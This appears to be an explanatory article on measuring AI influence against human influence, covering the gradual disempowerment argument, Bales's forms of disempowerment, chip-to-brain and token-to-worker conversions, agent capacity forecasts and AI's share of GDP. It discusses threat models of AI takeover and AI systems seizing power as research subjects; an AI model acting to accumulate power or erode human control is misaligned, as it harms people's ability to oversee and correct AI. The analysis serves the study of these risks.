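# Measuring AI influence against human influence, and whether the ratio could trigger intervention

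## What an AI-to-human influence ratio would measure, and why it was proposed

An AI-to-human influence ratio is a proposed statistic that divides the amount of the world's resources, decisions or options that artificial intelligence (AI) systems hold by the amount that people hold. Its proponents want a way to notice if people were losing control of events gradually, without a coup or a single disastrous decision.

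Ordinary vigilance works badly here because each decision to hand work to AI can be a good one. A bank that lets software approve small loans probably gets faster and cheaper decisions, and a ministry that lets software draft its letters frees its staff for other work. In an interview published by the American research institute RAND, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), its policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux worries that thousands or millions of reasonable delegations could add up to a situation in which no human is really deciding anything. He doubts that there would be a "clear, dramatic moment" of loss, and thinks the process might even feel like a relief. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same problem for armed forces, where small reductions in human control might go unnoticed until people have already ceded their authority.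 If no single event reveals the loss, the evidence has to come from totals and trends, and a ratio is about the simplest way to summarize them.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

Researchers call this worry gradual disempowerment, meaning that humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a sudden takeover. The standard statement is Kulveit and colleagues' *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025, first circulated that January). The paper assumes only that AI keeps improving until it is a more competitive alternative to people in one role after another, whereas most earlier accounts of AI risk depend on an abrupt jump in capabilities or a coordinated betrayal.

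Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures mostly produce things people want, though imperfectly and with no inherent guarantee. They attribute this partly to deliberate control, as when people vote or choose what to buy, and partly to these systems' need for people. A government needs people to pay taxes and staff its offices, so it has reasons to keep them educated and reasonably content, and its soldiers can refuse an order. A firm needs workers, who may leave, and customers, who must have wages to spend. This need is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

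Once machines can compete with people in nearly every role (Kulveit and colleagues include artistic creation and companionship along with labour and decision-making), a state could draw its revenue from automated firms and its force from automated weapons, and would no longer need its citizens for either. States that live on oil revenue are a rough precedent, because they depend less on their citizens' taxes and tend to answer to those citizens less. Elections might well continue, but votes would carry less weight because citizens could no longer put pressure on the state by stopping work, withholding taxes or refusing to fight.

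Two more steps explain how weakened human influence could keep declining. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff did. Losing influence in one domain also causes losses in the others, because money buys influence over regulation, regulation affects who makes money, and culture shapes what people think worth objecting to. A society can often use one of these domains to correct another, as when voters curb a monopoly, but it has little means of doing so if people lose influence in all three at once. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could end up permanently unable to command resources or affect outcomes. They class this as an existential catastrophe even if no AI system ever set out to seize power.

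Much of the argument depends on the claim that humans would lose control once they were no longer needed. Pensioners live on income from other people's work, and the law protects them; humanity might stand in the same relation to an AI economy. The natural reply is that pensioners are protected by a state that still needs its human population, and nobody knows how long that protection would outlast the need. The argument also requires AI to become competitive at almost all work, since even a few indispensable human roles would preserve some bargaining power. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that ranks global problems for people choosing careers, describes great uncertainty about how likely these scenarios are and includes the objection that the problem will be solved by default. The idea has still reached a general audience, through CBS News' *The AI doom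 scenario you've never heard of* in October 2026.

Uncertainty of this kind is a reason to want measurements, and Kulveit and colleagues ask for them. They suggest indicators for each domain:

- In the economy, the labour share (the part of national income that people receive for work), the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the scale of AI spending that nobody supervises.
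- In culture, AI's part of the content that people widely consume, and the prevalence and depth of personal relationships between people and AI systems.
- In the state, the complexity of legislation (a sign of whether people can still follow it), the role of AI in law, policy and security, and how far democratic procedures still change outcomes.

Several of these are already shares. Others, such as the complexity of legislation, are not quantities that AIs and humans each hold some of, so they cannot be converted into a ratio of AI to human influence.

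*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* restates a research agenda from Kulveit and colleagues, which also includes finding the thresholds beyond which human influence becomes critically compromised. Such a threshold could easily become a numeric trigger, a level of some metric at which a stated action becomes due. The agenda also includes distinguishing AI that augments people from AI that displaces them, which a ratio does badly. Software that drafts nine-tenths of a doctor's letters raises AI's measured share by the same amount whether the doctor reads every letter closely or signs them all unread.

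### Power over people and power to do things

Measuring influence requires defining it, and the word covers at least two things. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not do, from power-to, the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions. Money and control of useful technology both confer power-to. Bales is writing about AI systems that actively seize power, but the distinction applies equally well to a gradual loss of power.

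He then describes three forms that human disempowerment could take. Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people. A good basketball coach's power over a consenting team is legitimate, so it does not disempower the team. Incapacitation means that people lose the power to build flourishing lives, for example by getting food and shelter or forming friendships. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, whether people had exercised that influence through democratic votes or through the whims of a single dictator.

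Power-over always comes at someone's expense, but power-to need not. A researcher who cures cancer may grow rich, and the patients gain too. Bales shows that a simple argument from "AI systems will gain power" to "people will lose it" shifts from power-to in the premise to power-over in the conclusion. Anyone who infers from a rising AI-to-human ratio that people must have lost something makes the same shift. The inference is safe where the total is fixed, as with land or committee seats. But economic output and computing power can both grow, so AI's amount can rise sharply while the human amount stays the same or even increases.

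A ratio tracks disenfranchisement most closely, because disenfranchisement is largely a matter of who has the greater say. It captures domination only in part, because counting chips or decisions doesn't show whether the power behind them is legitimate. It can miss incapacitation altogether. Bales imagines a future in which people keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a galactic civilisation there. Any AI-to-human ratio of resources would be enormous, and people would have no say in the broadest course of events, but they might still live very well.

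The ratio could also mislead in the opposite direction, by looking reassuring when most people are badly off. People might collectively hold nine-tenths of everything while a few owners hold nearly all of that and the rest go hungry. A count of human choices would also credit some AI influence to humans, since a vote counts as human even if the voter's opinions came largely from an AI system. Bales notes that AI systems could influence civilisation indirectly in this way, by shaping what people believe and prefer. He does not class this as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues.

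### Share and ratio

Two different numbers go by similar names. Write A for the amount that AI systems hold and H for the amount that people hold, both in the same unit. The AI-to-human ratio is r = A / H. The AI share is AI's part of the joint total, s = A / (A + H). Dividing the top and bottom of the second fraction by H connects them:

s = r / (1 + r)

Suppose AI systems hold 50 units of something and people hold 100. The ratio of AI to human holdings is 50%, and AI's share of the total is one third. If AI's amount doubles to 100 while the human amount stays the same, the ratio doubles to 100% but the share rises only to one half. Unlike the share, which cannot exceed 100%, the ratio has no upper limit. A claim that AI "has reached 50%" could therefore mean that AI holds half as much as people or the same amount, so a proposal to act at some level needs to include the formula along with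 the number.

Measuring AI and human influence in the same unit is a demanding requirement. Bales avoids describing power as zero-sum partly because one would first have to quantify gains and losses, and show that they reduce to a common measure, before saying that they cancel. The requirement is easy to meet for chips or dollars, but nobody has met it for influence in general.

### Stocks, flows and unused power

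A stock is an amount that exists at a moment, such as wealth or installed computing capacity. A flow is an amount per period, such as yearly spending or the number of decisions taken in a month. AI's share of a stock can differ greatly from its share of the related flow. Suppose AI systems control 10 of the world's 100 units of wealth, the total grows by 5 units in a year, and half of the growth goes to AI. AI's share of that year's growth is 50%, but its share of total wealth has risen only from 10% to about 12%. A rise in AI's influence therefore shows up earlier in the flow. However, AI's share of the flow can also fall back the next year, so a single high reading means less than a high share of the stock, which takes longer to build up and to undo.

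Having influence also differs from exercising it. Bales starts from the view that being able to control people is enough to dominate them, even if no one uses that ability. An AI system that could shut down a power grid but never does has influence that wouldn't appear in a log of its actions. The same distinction applies to human influence, where it may matter more. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an outcome in which formal authority persists after effective influence has disappeared. A committee that never uses its right of veto is a small example. It would appear to be in charge if we counted legal powers, but to have no influence if we counted interventions.

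In the RAND interview, Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations and how much time they have to decide. These measure whether people exercise their control over decisions. A falling override rate could mean that people have stopped paying attention or that the recommendations have improved. The time available for each decision helps separate the two explanations. An official who has an hour per case may be accepting recommendations because they agree with them, but one who has ten seconds probably isn't reviewing anything.

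### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Shares and ratios don't show whether the underlying amounts have grown or shrunk. In the earlier example of 50 units for AI and 100 for humans, if AI's amount quadruples while the human amount doubles, the ratio rises from 50% to 100%, even though people have twice as much as before. If a depression instead halves both amounts, the ratio stays at 50%, even though people are much worse off. A ratio therefore measures relative disempowerment (having less influence than others have) but not absolute disempowerment (being less able than before to get what one wants).

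An AI system designed to increase human power could still gain power relative to individual humans. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops a goal that would have AI systems increase a measure of human power, and it lists growing inequality of power between individual humans and AI systems among the possible side effects. It also calls it debatable whether a power-seeking robot is a problem if human power rises along with the robot's.

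Other researchers have used absolute measures. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who consults an AI adviser. Its index is what that person could have attained alone minus what they can now expect to attain, both judged by the goals they had at the outset. The index does not include the adviser's own power. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) grades real conversations on Claude.ai, the website of Anthropic's AI assistant, by their potential to disempower the user. On its scale for value judgements, an assistant that helps someone clarify their own values rates "none", and one that has become the user's arbiter of right and wrong rates "moderate". This is evidence about particular people in particular situations, and it gives no total for AI to compare with a total for humanity.

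A relative measure is useful because some goods go to whoever has more. In a land auction or a war, being richer or better armed than one's grandparents doesn't help if the other side has pulled further ahead. According to the gradual disempowerment argument, people who fall far enough behind in relative terms will eventually lose in absolute terms too, because institutions will stop having reasons to serve them. If that is right, a ratio could give warning while living standards are still rising and absolute measures show nothing wrong, though a high ratio may be harmless if the argument is mistaken.

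Even a correct warning would not show whether people could recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* places effective human agency on a scale from 0 to 1 and treats a low value as describing a current state. Disempowerment is permanent only if people also have no realistic way to restore the influence they lost. Two societies with the same ratio could differ on this point if one had kept staff who could still do the work by hand and the other had let them go.

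### What people propose to count

Influence has no meter, so each proposal counts a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that nobody can measure directly. Four come up repeatedly:

- **Computing power:** the processing capacity of AI chips, set against an estimate of the capacity of human brains.
- **Economic activity:** what AI systems produce, earn or spend, perhaps as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year.
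- **Decisions:** who is able to settle a question, which a RAND model studies by looking at the make-up of the groups that can do so.
- **Options:** the actions open to AI systems and to people, which a proposed "doomsday clock" would compare, with its alarm at 50%.

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) says that there are no widely accepted measures for tracking the erosion of human decision-making. *The AI Power Disparity Index* reports that there is also no aggregate index or dedicated set of indicators for tracking how power is shifting among the companies and other parties with a stake in AI. Early attempts at monitoring include *Tracking AI Influence*, a public website that aims to gather indicators of AI's influence over the economy, culture and society in one place.

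Better data would settle only part of this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that any assessment of lost influence involves normative judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests are represented. Two analysts with the same figures could disagree about whether an AI system that writes most of a country's songs has taken more influence from its people than one that sets most of its prices.

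## Comparing computing power and AI agents with human brains and workers

Computing power is the easiest of these proxies to count, because a few companies design nearly all of the world's AI chips and their accounts show roughly how many they sell. The human side of the ratio is harder to measure. People have no rated speed, so any comparison needs a figure for how much computing power is equivalent to one person.

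Analysts have used two methods to convert AI capacity into an equivalent number of people. One divides the operations that chips can perform each second by an estimate of the number needed to match a human brain. The other divides the number of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) that AI systems produce in a day by the number equivalent to a person's working day. In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that gathers data on AI, applied both methods to the chips that OpenAI uses to run its models. The first gave about 100,000 people and the second gave 7 million.

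### Converting chips into brains

Chips differ in speed, so analysts usually count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates worldwide totals from company earnings, analysts' figures and press reports. For Nvidia, which accounts for over 60% of the total, Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from revenue and prices. It then compares the result with Nvidia's statement that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million newer Blackwell chips by October 2025.

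About 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million of them, up from 103,000 two years earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format commonly used to run AI models. Together, the world's AI chips could therefore perform about 3.2 × 10^22 operations a second.

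For the brain, Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways of making an estimate:

- Work out how much computing it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it does.
- Take a part that artificial systems can already imitate, such as the retina, and scale up to the whole brain.
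- Use the brain's energy budget and the physical limits on computation to set an upper bound.
- Infer its capacity from how much information its parts exchange.

Carlsmith found estimates of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second plausible, mainly on the strength of the first method. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, and gave a probability below 10% that the task needs more than 10^21. Dividing the world's chips by the middle and the two ends of his range gives very different results:

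| Operations per second for one brain | Brains that the world's AI chips would match, end of 2025 | AI-to-human ratio (8.2 billion people) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 3.2 billion | 39% |
| 10^15 | 32 million | 0.4% |
| 10^17 | 320,000 | 0.004% |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 10,000 for the same chips. If matching one human brain takes 10^21 operations a second, which Carlsmith considered unlikely but did not exclude, all the AI chips in the world would match 32 people.

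Carlsmith also asked a narrower question than the table suggests. He estimated how much computing power would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software, and warned that his figures do not identify an amount uniquely equivalent to a brain. A well-designed program might need much less, and no amount of hardware would be enough without the right program. He also assumed ample memory, but one researcher he cites had no room to store the 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths in a brain simulation and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every step.

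This uncertainty affects the level of the ratio much more than its trend. If the right figure is 10^14 and someone uses 10^15, the ratio comes out ten times too low in every year but still grows at the correct rate. Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The human population has barely changed over that time, so we can say with some confidence that the ratio has more than tripled each year, even though we don't know whether it is closer to 39% or 0.004%.

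### Converting tokens into workers

The token method uses the number of tokens AI systems produce and the number needed to do one person's work, so it doesn't require an estimate of the brain's computing power.

One of Epoch AI's two estimates of OpenAI's output is based on computing capacity. Using press reports, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips in autumn 2025, with about 480,000 of them used for inference (running finished models rather than training new ones). Chips doing inference reach only a fraction of their rated speed, which Epoch AI took to be 5% to 30%, so these would perform about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, needed perhaps 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives an output of 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

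The other estimate was based on usage. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day, at an average of 4,000 tokens each. Adding a quarter for developers who connect their own software to the model brings the total to 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and got a median of 19 trillion.

It then estimated the human equivalent, again in two ways. People think at around 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by that gives about 80 million workers, if a GPT-5 token achieves as much as a token of human thought.

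The second conversion replaces that assumption with results from METR, which tests AI systems on tasks of known length. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. Eight hours of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would do the daily work of 2.4 million to 24 million people.

I̶n̶ principle the METR conversion is better because it compares finished work with finished work.

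But METR's tasks come mostly from software, and the rate varies by task. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking would take. Epoch AI therefore mixed the two conversions, which produced a median of 7 million workers and a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

The 7 million are human-equivalent workers, a unit that applies only to tasks AI can do. Epoch AI stresses that OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees, because most jobs include tasks that GPT-5 would have failed at no matter how many tokens it used.

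The median is about 15 workers per H100-equivalent running inference. As a crude global estimate, if every company's chips did as well and the same 44% of them were running models, the world's 16 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 would have been equivalent to about 100 million workers. That is around 3% of the roughly 3.5 billion people in work.

### Why the two methods disagree

For the brain method, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day by the number a brain would perform in a day at 10^15 a second. The result is about 116,000, which Epoch AI rounded to 100,000. It describes this as 500 times smaller than its token estimate, but its figures imply that it is about 60 times smaller.

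The factor of 60 comes from two differences between the methods. If 10^25 operations a day do the work of 7 million people, each person accounts for about 1.4 × 10^18 operations a day, or 5 × 10^13 a second over eight hours. The brain method counts 10^15 operations a second for each person, which is 20 times as many, and counts them over 24 hours, which is three times as long.

The factor of three is only a choice of units, since a brain runs day and night but an employee works only part of that time. The factor of 20 is a substantive claim that GPT-5 can do an hour of suitable work with a twentieth of the computing in Carlsmith's middle estimate. This is plausible enough, because a brain also has to see, hear and move a body while it debugs a program, and 5 × 10^13 is still within Carlsmith's range.

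The brain method alone can give very different answers for the same company. The figure of 116,000 brains for OpenAI counts only the chips that were running models, at the speeds they actually reach. Counting all 1.1 million of OpenAI's H100-equivalents at their rated speed, as the worldwide table does, gives 2.2 million brains. If the table used the first method, its total of 32 million brains would fall to about 1.7 million, or 0.02% of humanity.

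### How many agents the next chips could run

Epoch AI returned to the question in October 2026, this time counting agents. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, define an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which carry out long programming tasks. They started from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory for 2025 through 2027, because AI chips need this fast memory and its supply limits how many can be made. They calculated how many Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, the industry could produce with that memory, then multiplied by the number of sessions each chip could run at once.

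Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists the result as 33 to 171 million simultaneous agents on frontier models, the most capable available. Efficient open models would allow billions. Li and Bye get about 1.9 billion with one of these, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives nearly 2 billion as the upper bound.

Agents can run for all 168 hours of a week, about four times as long as a full-time employee works. Li and Bye therefore count the frontier agents as equal, in hours worked, to 140 to 700 million full-time workers, and the DeepSeek agents as equal to 8 billion. With 3.5 billion human workers, AI hours would be 4% to 20% of human hours using frontier models, and over 200% using the cheaper DeepSeek model. An analyst could thus move the ratio from far below 100% to far above it by assuming a different model on the same hardware.

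All these figures are upper limits, because they assume that the chips reach finished data centres and run agents instead of training new models, and that somebody has work for every session. In a separate calculation of possible revenue, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of computing serves paying customers, which would mean 7 to 34 million frontier agents doing paid work.

We also can't read the new figures as growth from the 7 million workers of 2025, because they measure session time in hours, while a human-equivalent worker is a unit of completed work. Li and Bye point out that agents can work much faster than people and that the quality of their work varies, so an agent-hour might be worth several human hours or almost none.

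### Why agent capacity is growing faster than raw computing power

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), Li reported that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power, measured in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold. To measure the capacity to run agents, Li built an index that includes memory and communication between chips as well as speed.

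Memory matters because of how language models produce text. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The model first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes so much arithmetic per byte of data that the chips' computing speed is the limit. It then writes its answer one token at a time. At each step the chips must read 500 gigabytes of parameters from memory, plus a stored record of each user's conversation, and the arithmetic units are idle much of the time because the data arrives too slowly.

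When a model serves many users together, one reading of its parameters serves them all. The conversation records don't benefit in this way, because each belongs to one user and gets longer as the conversation goes on. Agents' records are especially long. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) helped to introduce a test of chips on agentic programming, also called AgentX, in which over 95% of lookups find material that the model has already processed and stored.

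Chips produce far fewer tokens per second when conversations are long. Epoch AI calculated that the GB200 and GB300 chips in existence at the end of 2025 could run Kimi K2.6 fast enough to write 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input. With 128,000 tokens of input, the same chips could write 500 million tokens a second. At 240,000 tokens per worker per working day, the chips would match the output of 7.2 billion workers with the shorter input and 180 million with the longer one.

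Newer chips have more memory and faster connections, so each adds more agents than its arithmetic speed would suggest, though how many more is unsettled. Epoch AI's May analysis put annual growth at 3.4-fold for computing power and 4.1-fold for memory bandwidth (the rate at which chips can read data), and found that capacity for both short and long requests grew at about the same rate as computing power. A single index may also be a poor fit for some agents. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) reports that the amount of memory agents need relative to computing varies substantially with the task and the model's design.

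If both November rates continued for three years, the capacity to run agents would grow about 5.5 times as much as raw computing power, so the two measures could reach a given threshold years apart. Neither measure includes improvements in the models themselves, although Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

### Could most intellectual capacity be in data centres by 2028?

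In February 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them, which would put the AI-to-human ratio above 100%. How likely this is depends mostly on what counts as intellectual capacity.

If raw computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the 16 million H100-equivalents of 2025 would become about 280 million by the end of 2028. At 10^15 operations a second per brain, these would match 560 million brains, or 7% of the human population, and the forecast would fail badly if it means brain-equivalents. At 10^13, the ratio would already reach about 100% at the end of 2026. For it to reach 100% at the end of 2028, the figure per brain would have to be about 7 × 10^13, which is inside Carlsmith's range but well below his middle estimate. This assumes that every chip runs at its full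 rated speed.

Another possible definition compares hours. Using only chips shipped by the end of 2027, the 1.9 billion DeepSeek agents would work more than twice as many hours as all human workers, so on this measure the statement could come true a year early. But people also think when they are not at work. If we count 16 waking hours a day for 8.2 billion people, the same agents' hours equal only 35% of the human total, and the frontier agents' hours equal between 0.6% and 3%.

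One could also multiply the number of AI copies by their speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario about rapid AI progress, projected that a leading company would be able to run about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, or 50 million after counting speed. Applying the same factor to Epoch AI's 171 million frontier agents would give 8.6 billion, just enough to make Altman right, but that calculation isn't valid because a chip that serves each session faster generally serves fewer sessions at once.

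None of these definitions covers intellectual capacity in the ordinary sense, which concerns the problems somebody can solve. Simple addition measures this poorly because a million copies of one model have much the same gaps in their knowledge. Epoch AI has also argued that the difficulty of dividing and recombining work could hold back even millions of virtual researchers.

Results are a more direct guide, at least in fields that record who did what. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged some use of AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. Mathematicians may not disclose all their AI use, and AI is unusually well suited to mathematics. Still, 6% is far below half, and the rapid rise in acknowledged use since April is a reason not to extrapolate confidently in either direction.

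### What computing power misses

Installed capacity counts all the computing power that exists, including some that is always idle. Epoch AI's 2026 analyses differ on how much will be idle. In May, it estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, far faster than supply, and expected a shortage. In October, Li and Bye thought a glut of agents was possible if demand failed to keep up with construction.

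Counting the tokens that people and agents use would exclude idle chips, but it can overstate AI's share. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers traffic on a service that connects customers to many companies' models. Agents sent 79% of the service's tokens in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025. This doesn't establish that AI's share has passed 50%, because an agent may call a model dozens or even hundreds of times to finish one task, sending its earlier work through again at each call. The human 21% also covers only what people send to AI models through OpenRouter, which leaves out nearly all human thought.

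The estimate also depends on whether it counts the tokens that models read or only those they write. Google reported processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across its services, which very likely includes the text its models read. Epoch AI estimates that the models were writing about 130 million tokens a second. At 240,000 tokens a day per person, Google's systems would amount to 430 million workers if all processed tokens are counted, and 47 million if only written tokens are.

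A total also leaves out differences in skill. A hundred million AI workers who can write software but can't install a boiler would compete heavily with programmers and hardly at all with plumbers. A worker-equivalent ratio could therefore pass 100% while people still held many indispensable roles and the bargaining power that comes with them.

Finally, computing capacity does not measure influence, since millions of sessions that summarize search results may change less than one session that approves a city's budget. Chip data are better at showing who has access to the hardware. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Laws that set limits on the computing used to train a model do not have to compare it with people, but a ratio of AI to human influence does. The same chip may also belong to a cloud company,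 run a model that a second company trained, and follow the instructions of a customer at a third.

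## Measuring AI's share of economic activity

National accounts divide a country's income mainly between labour, which receives wages and benefits, and capital, which receives profits, rent and interest. One proposal is to add a third entry, an AI share of GDP, for income from work that AI systems do. This share would mostly leave out idle chips, because customers rarely pay for work they don't want. Governments already collect the figures needed for the human side of the comparison.

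No statistical office can yet measure AI's share of economic activity. Suppose a bank replaces ten loan officers with software. Their salaries drop out of labour income, and the bank's saving appears as higher profit or cheaper loans, with nothing to connect it to AI. The bank's payment for the software is counted as software industry income, along with income from payroll programs and video games. If the AI is bundled with ordinary office software, even the seller may not know how much of the price is for AI. Researchers at Brookings, an American think tank, list free and bundled AI services among the things whose value national accounts miss.

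GDP also counts only finished products, to avoid counting the same work twice. If a law firm pays $100 for AI services and sells the resulting contract to a family for $1,000, GDP includes the $1,000 but doesn't separate out AI's contribution. Korinek and McKelvey explain in *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026) that most AI output is an input like this. The 2025 edition of the international rules for national accounts makes AI a distinct asset, which should at least help show how much firms invest in it. But Coyle and Poquiz (2025) find in *Making AI Count* that AI-related investments, inputs and outputs remain difficult to value.

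### An estimate of AI GDP

Korinek and McKelvey's measure for the United States comes closest to an AI share of economic activity. They define AI GDP as the value that comes from AI computation instead of human brainpower. To separate the two, they imagine every data centre and AI laboratory on an island that trades with the human economy. The island sells AI services and buys electricity and labour, and its GDP is what it produces minus what it buys.

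Most of the figures had to be estimated. Korinek and McKelvey used electricity consumption to estimate how many hours US AI chips had run, then multiplied those hours by the cost of renting the chips, which gave $219 billion for 2025. They assumed that half of this computing went into developing models and half into running them for users, and that companies sold the second half for 1.5 times its cost. This gave $110 billion of new models and $164 billion of services. Subtracting $23 billion for power and labour left an AI GDP of about $250 billion, up from $42 billion in 2023.

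This total is similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines and about 0.8% of an economy of roughly $31 trillion. The method starts from computing rather than sales, so it includes free chatbots. But the total depends on the assumed split between development and use and on the assumed profit margin, and AI companies disclose little about either.

Epoch AI calculates a larger figure for investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking, which reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, up from 0.7%. None of this counts towards AI GDP on the island definition, because the human economy makes the chips and buildings and the island imports them. Even the hardware is hard to capture in official statistics. Epoch AI estimates that they have understated US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that Nvidia generates in the country.

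### Four measures of one economy

"AI's share of the economy" could mean at least four things: its share of tasks, its share of what people spend, the share of income that goes to capital instead of labour, or the share of assets and spending that AI systems direct without anyone's approval. A toy economy shows how much these shares can differ.

In a hypothetical economy with 100 equally demanding tasks, people do 50 at $50 each and AI does the other 50 at $2 each. AI's share is 50% by tasks but about 4% by payment ($100 of $2,600). The corresponding AI-to-human ratios are 100% and 4%. Measuring only payments would make AI seem almost unimportant, although half the economy's work would stop if it failed.

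Labour's share also depends on who keeps the savings. If competition forces firms to sell AI's tasks for the $2 they cost, workers receive $2,500 of the $2,600 customers pay, so the labour share is 96%. If firms face little competition and still charge $50 for every task, customers pay $5,000 and workers still receive $2,500. The labour share falls to 50%, although AI does the same tasks at the same cost. Most of the other half is profit for the firms that use AI, and the AI supplier still gets just $100.

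To get the fourth measure, let one of the AI's tasks be purchasing, and let the AI place orders worth $1,000 without asking anyone.

| Measure | If customers get the savings | If firms keep the savings |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI does | 50% | 50% |
| Payments for AI's work | 4% | 2% |
| Income that is not wages | 4% | 50% |
| Spending that AI directs alone | 38% | 20% |

The fourth measure is the closest to influence, since a purchasing system that costs a few dollars can decide which suppliers stay in business. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to hand AI more decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers, and consumers to rely on it for recommendations. National accounts don't record any of this. A company could measure part of it by adding up how much its payment controls let software spend without a signature. But that total would fall to zero if a manager began signing each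 day's orders in one batch, even without reading them.

Counting tasks has its own weakness, because the count depends on how work is divided. Booking a business trip could be one task or six. Economists therefore usually weight each kind of work by what people earned for it before AI arrived. In the toy economy, valuing AI's 50 tasks at the old wage of $50 restores its share to 50%.

### How falling prices hide a growing role

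AI's payment ratio is its task ratio multiplied by its price relative to human work:

payments to AI / payments to people = (AI tasks / human tasks) × (AI price / human price)

In the toy economy, the payment ratio is 1 × 0.04, or 4%. If AI takes over ten more tasks while its price falls from $2 to 50 cents, the task ratio rises to 1.5 but the price ratio falls to 0.01. The payment ratio then drops to 1.5%, so AI appears less important in the accounts even though it does more of the work.

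Something like this happened with computer chips. Korinek and McKelvey point out that the semiconductor industry's share of GDP stayed modest and fairly stable for decades while its products improved enormously, because each generation cost much less for the same performance.

AI's share of payments has risen so far, even though its price has fallen quickly. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of running AI at a given level of ability fell by about 94% a year, a factor of 16, after adjusting for models' increasingly long answers. Use grew about 39-fold a year over the same period, so spending still rose about 2.4-fold a year. AI's share would begin to shrink if prices kept falling at this rate and use grew less than 16-fold a year.

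AI's share of payments could also rise sharply without AI doing any more work. AI companies now compete mainly with one another and with last year's models. Korinek and McKelvey suggest that AI's price may instead come to be compared with the wage of the person it replaces, which would slow the fall in prices or even reverse it. If the supplier in the toy economy had no rivals and raised its price from $2 to $25, AI's share of payments would rise from 4% to 33%, even though AI still did the same 50 tasks.

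One remedy is to value every year's output at the prices of a single year, as statisticians do when they calculate real growth. For AI, the results are hard to interpret. Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP for 2025 is 0.8% of the US economy in current prices, but in 2023 prices it is $31 trillion, about as much as the entire US economy produced. The larger figure can't usefully be read as AI's share, because people would never have bought so much AI at 2023 prices, and they use a good deal of it for work that nobody would have paid a person to do. Korinek and McKelvey also caution that their quality adjustment relies on benchmark scores, whose connection with economic value is uncertain.

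### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) connects the task measure to the labour share. The working paper, from the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes Claude, models the US economy from 2026 to 2030 under three settings. Korinek and colleagues present the settings as ways to compare assumptions and do not assign them probabilities.

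In the model, the economy's work consists of tasks, such as reviewing contracts, and each task has many instances, such as reviewing one contract. Either labour or capital performs each instance, whichever is cheaper, and AI counts as capital. If a worker uses AI as an aid, labour still performs the instance, but faster. If AI performs it alone, the payment goes to capital. Only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs, with 62% of employment) are directly exposed. Workers who lose these jobs have to look for work elsewhere, which takes time and raises unemployment.

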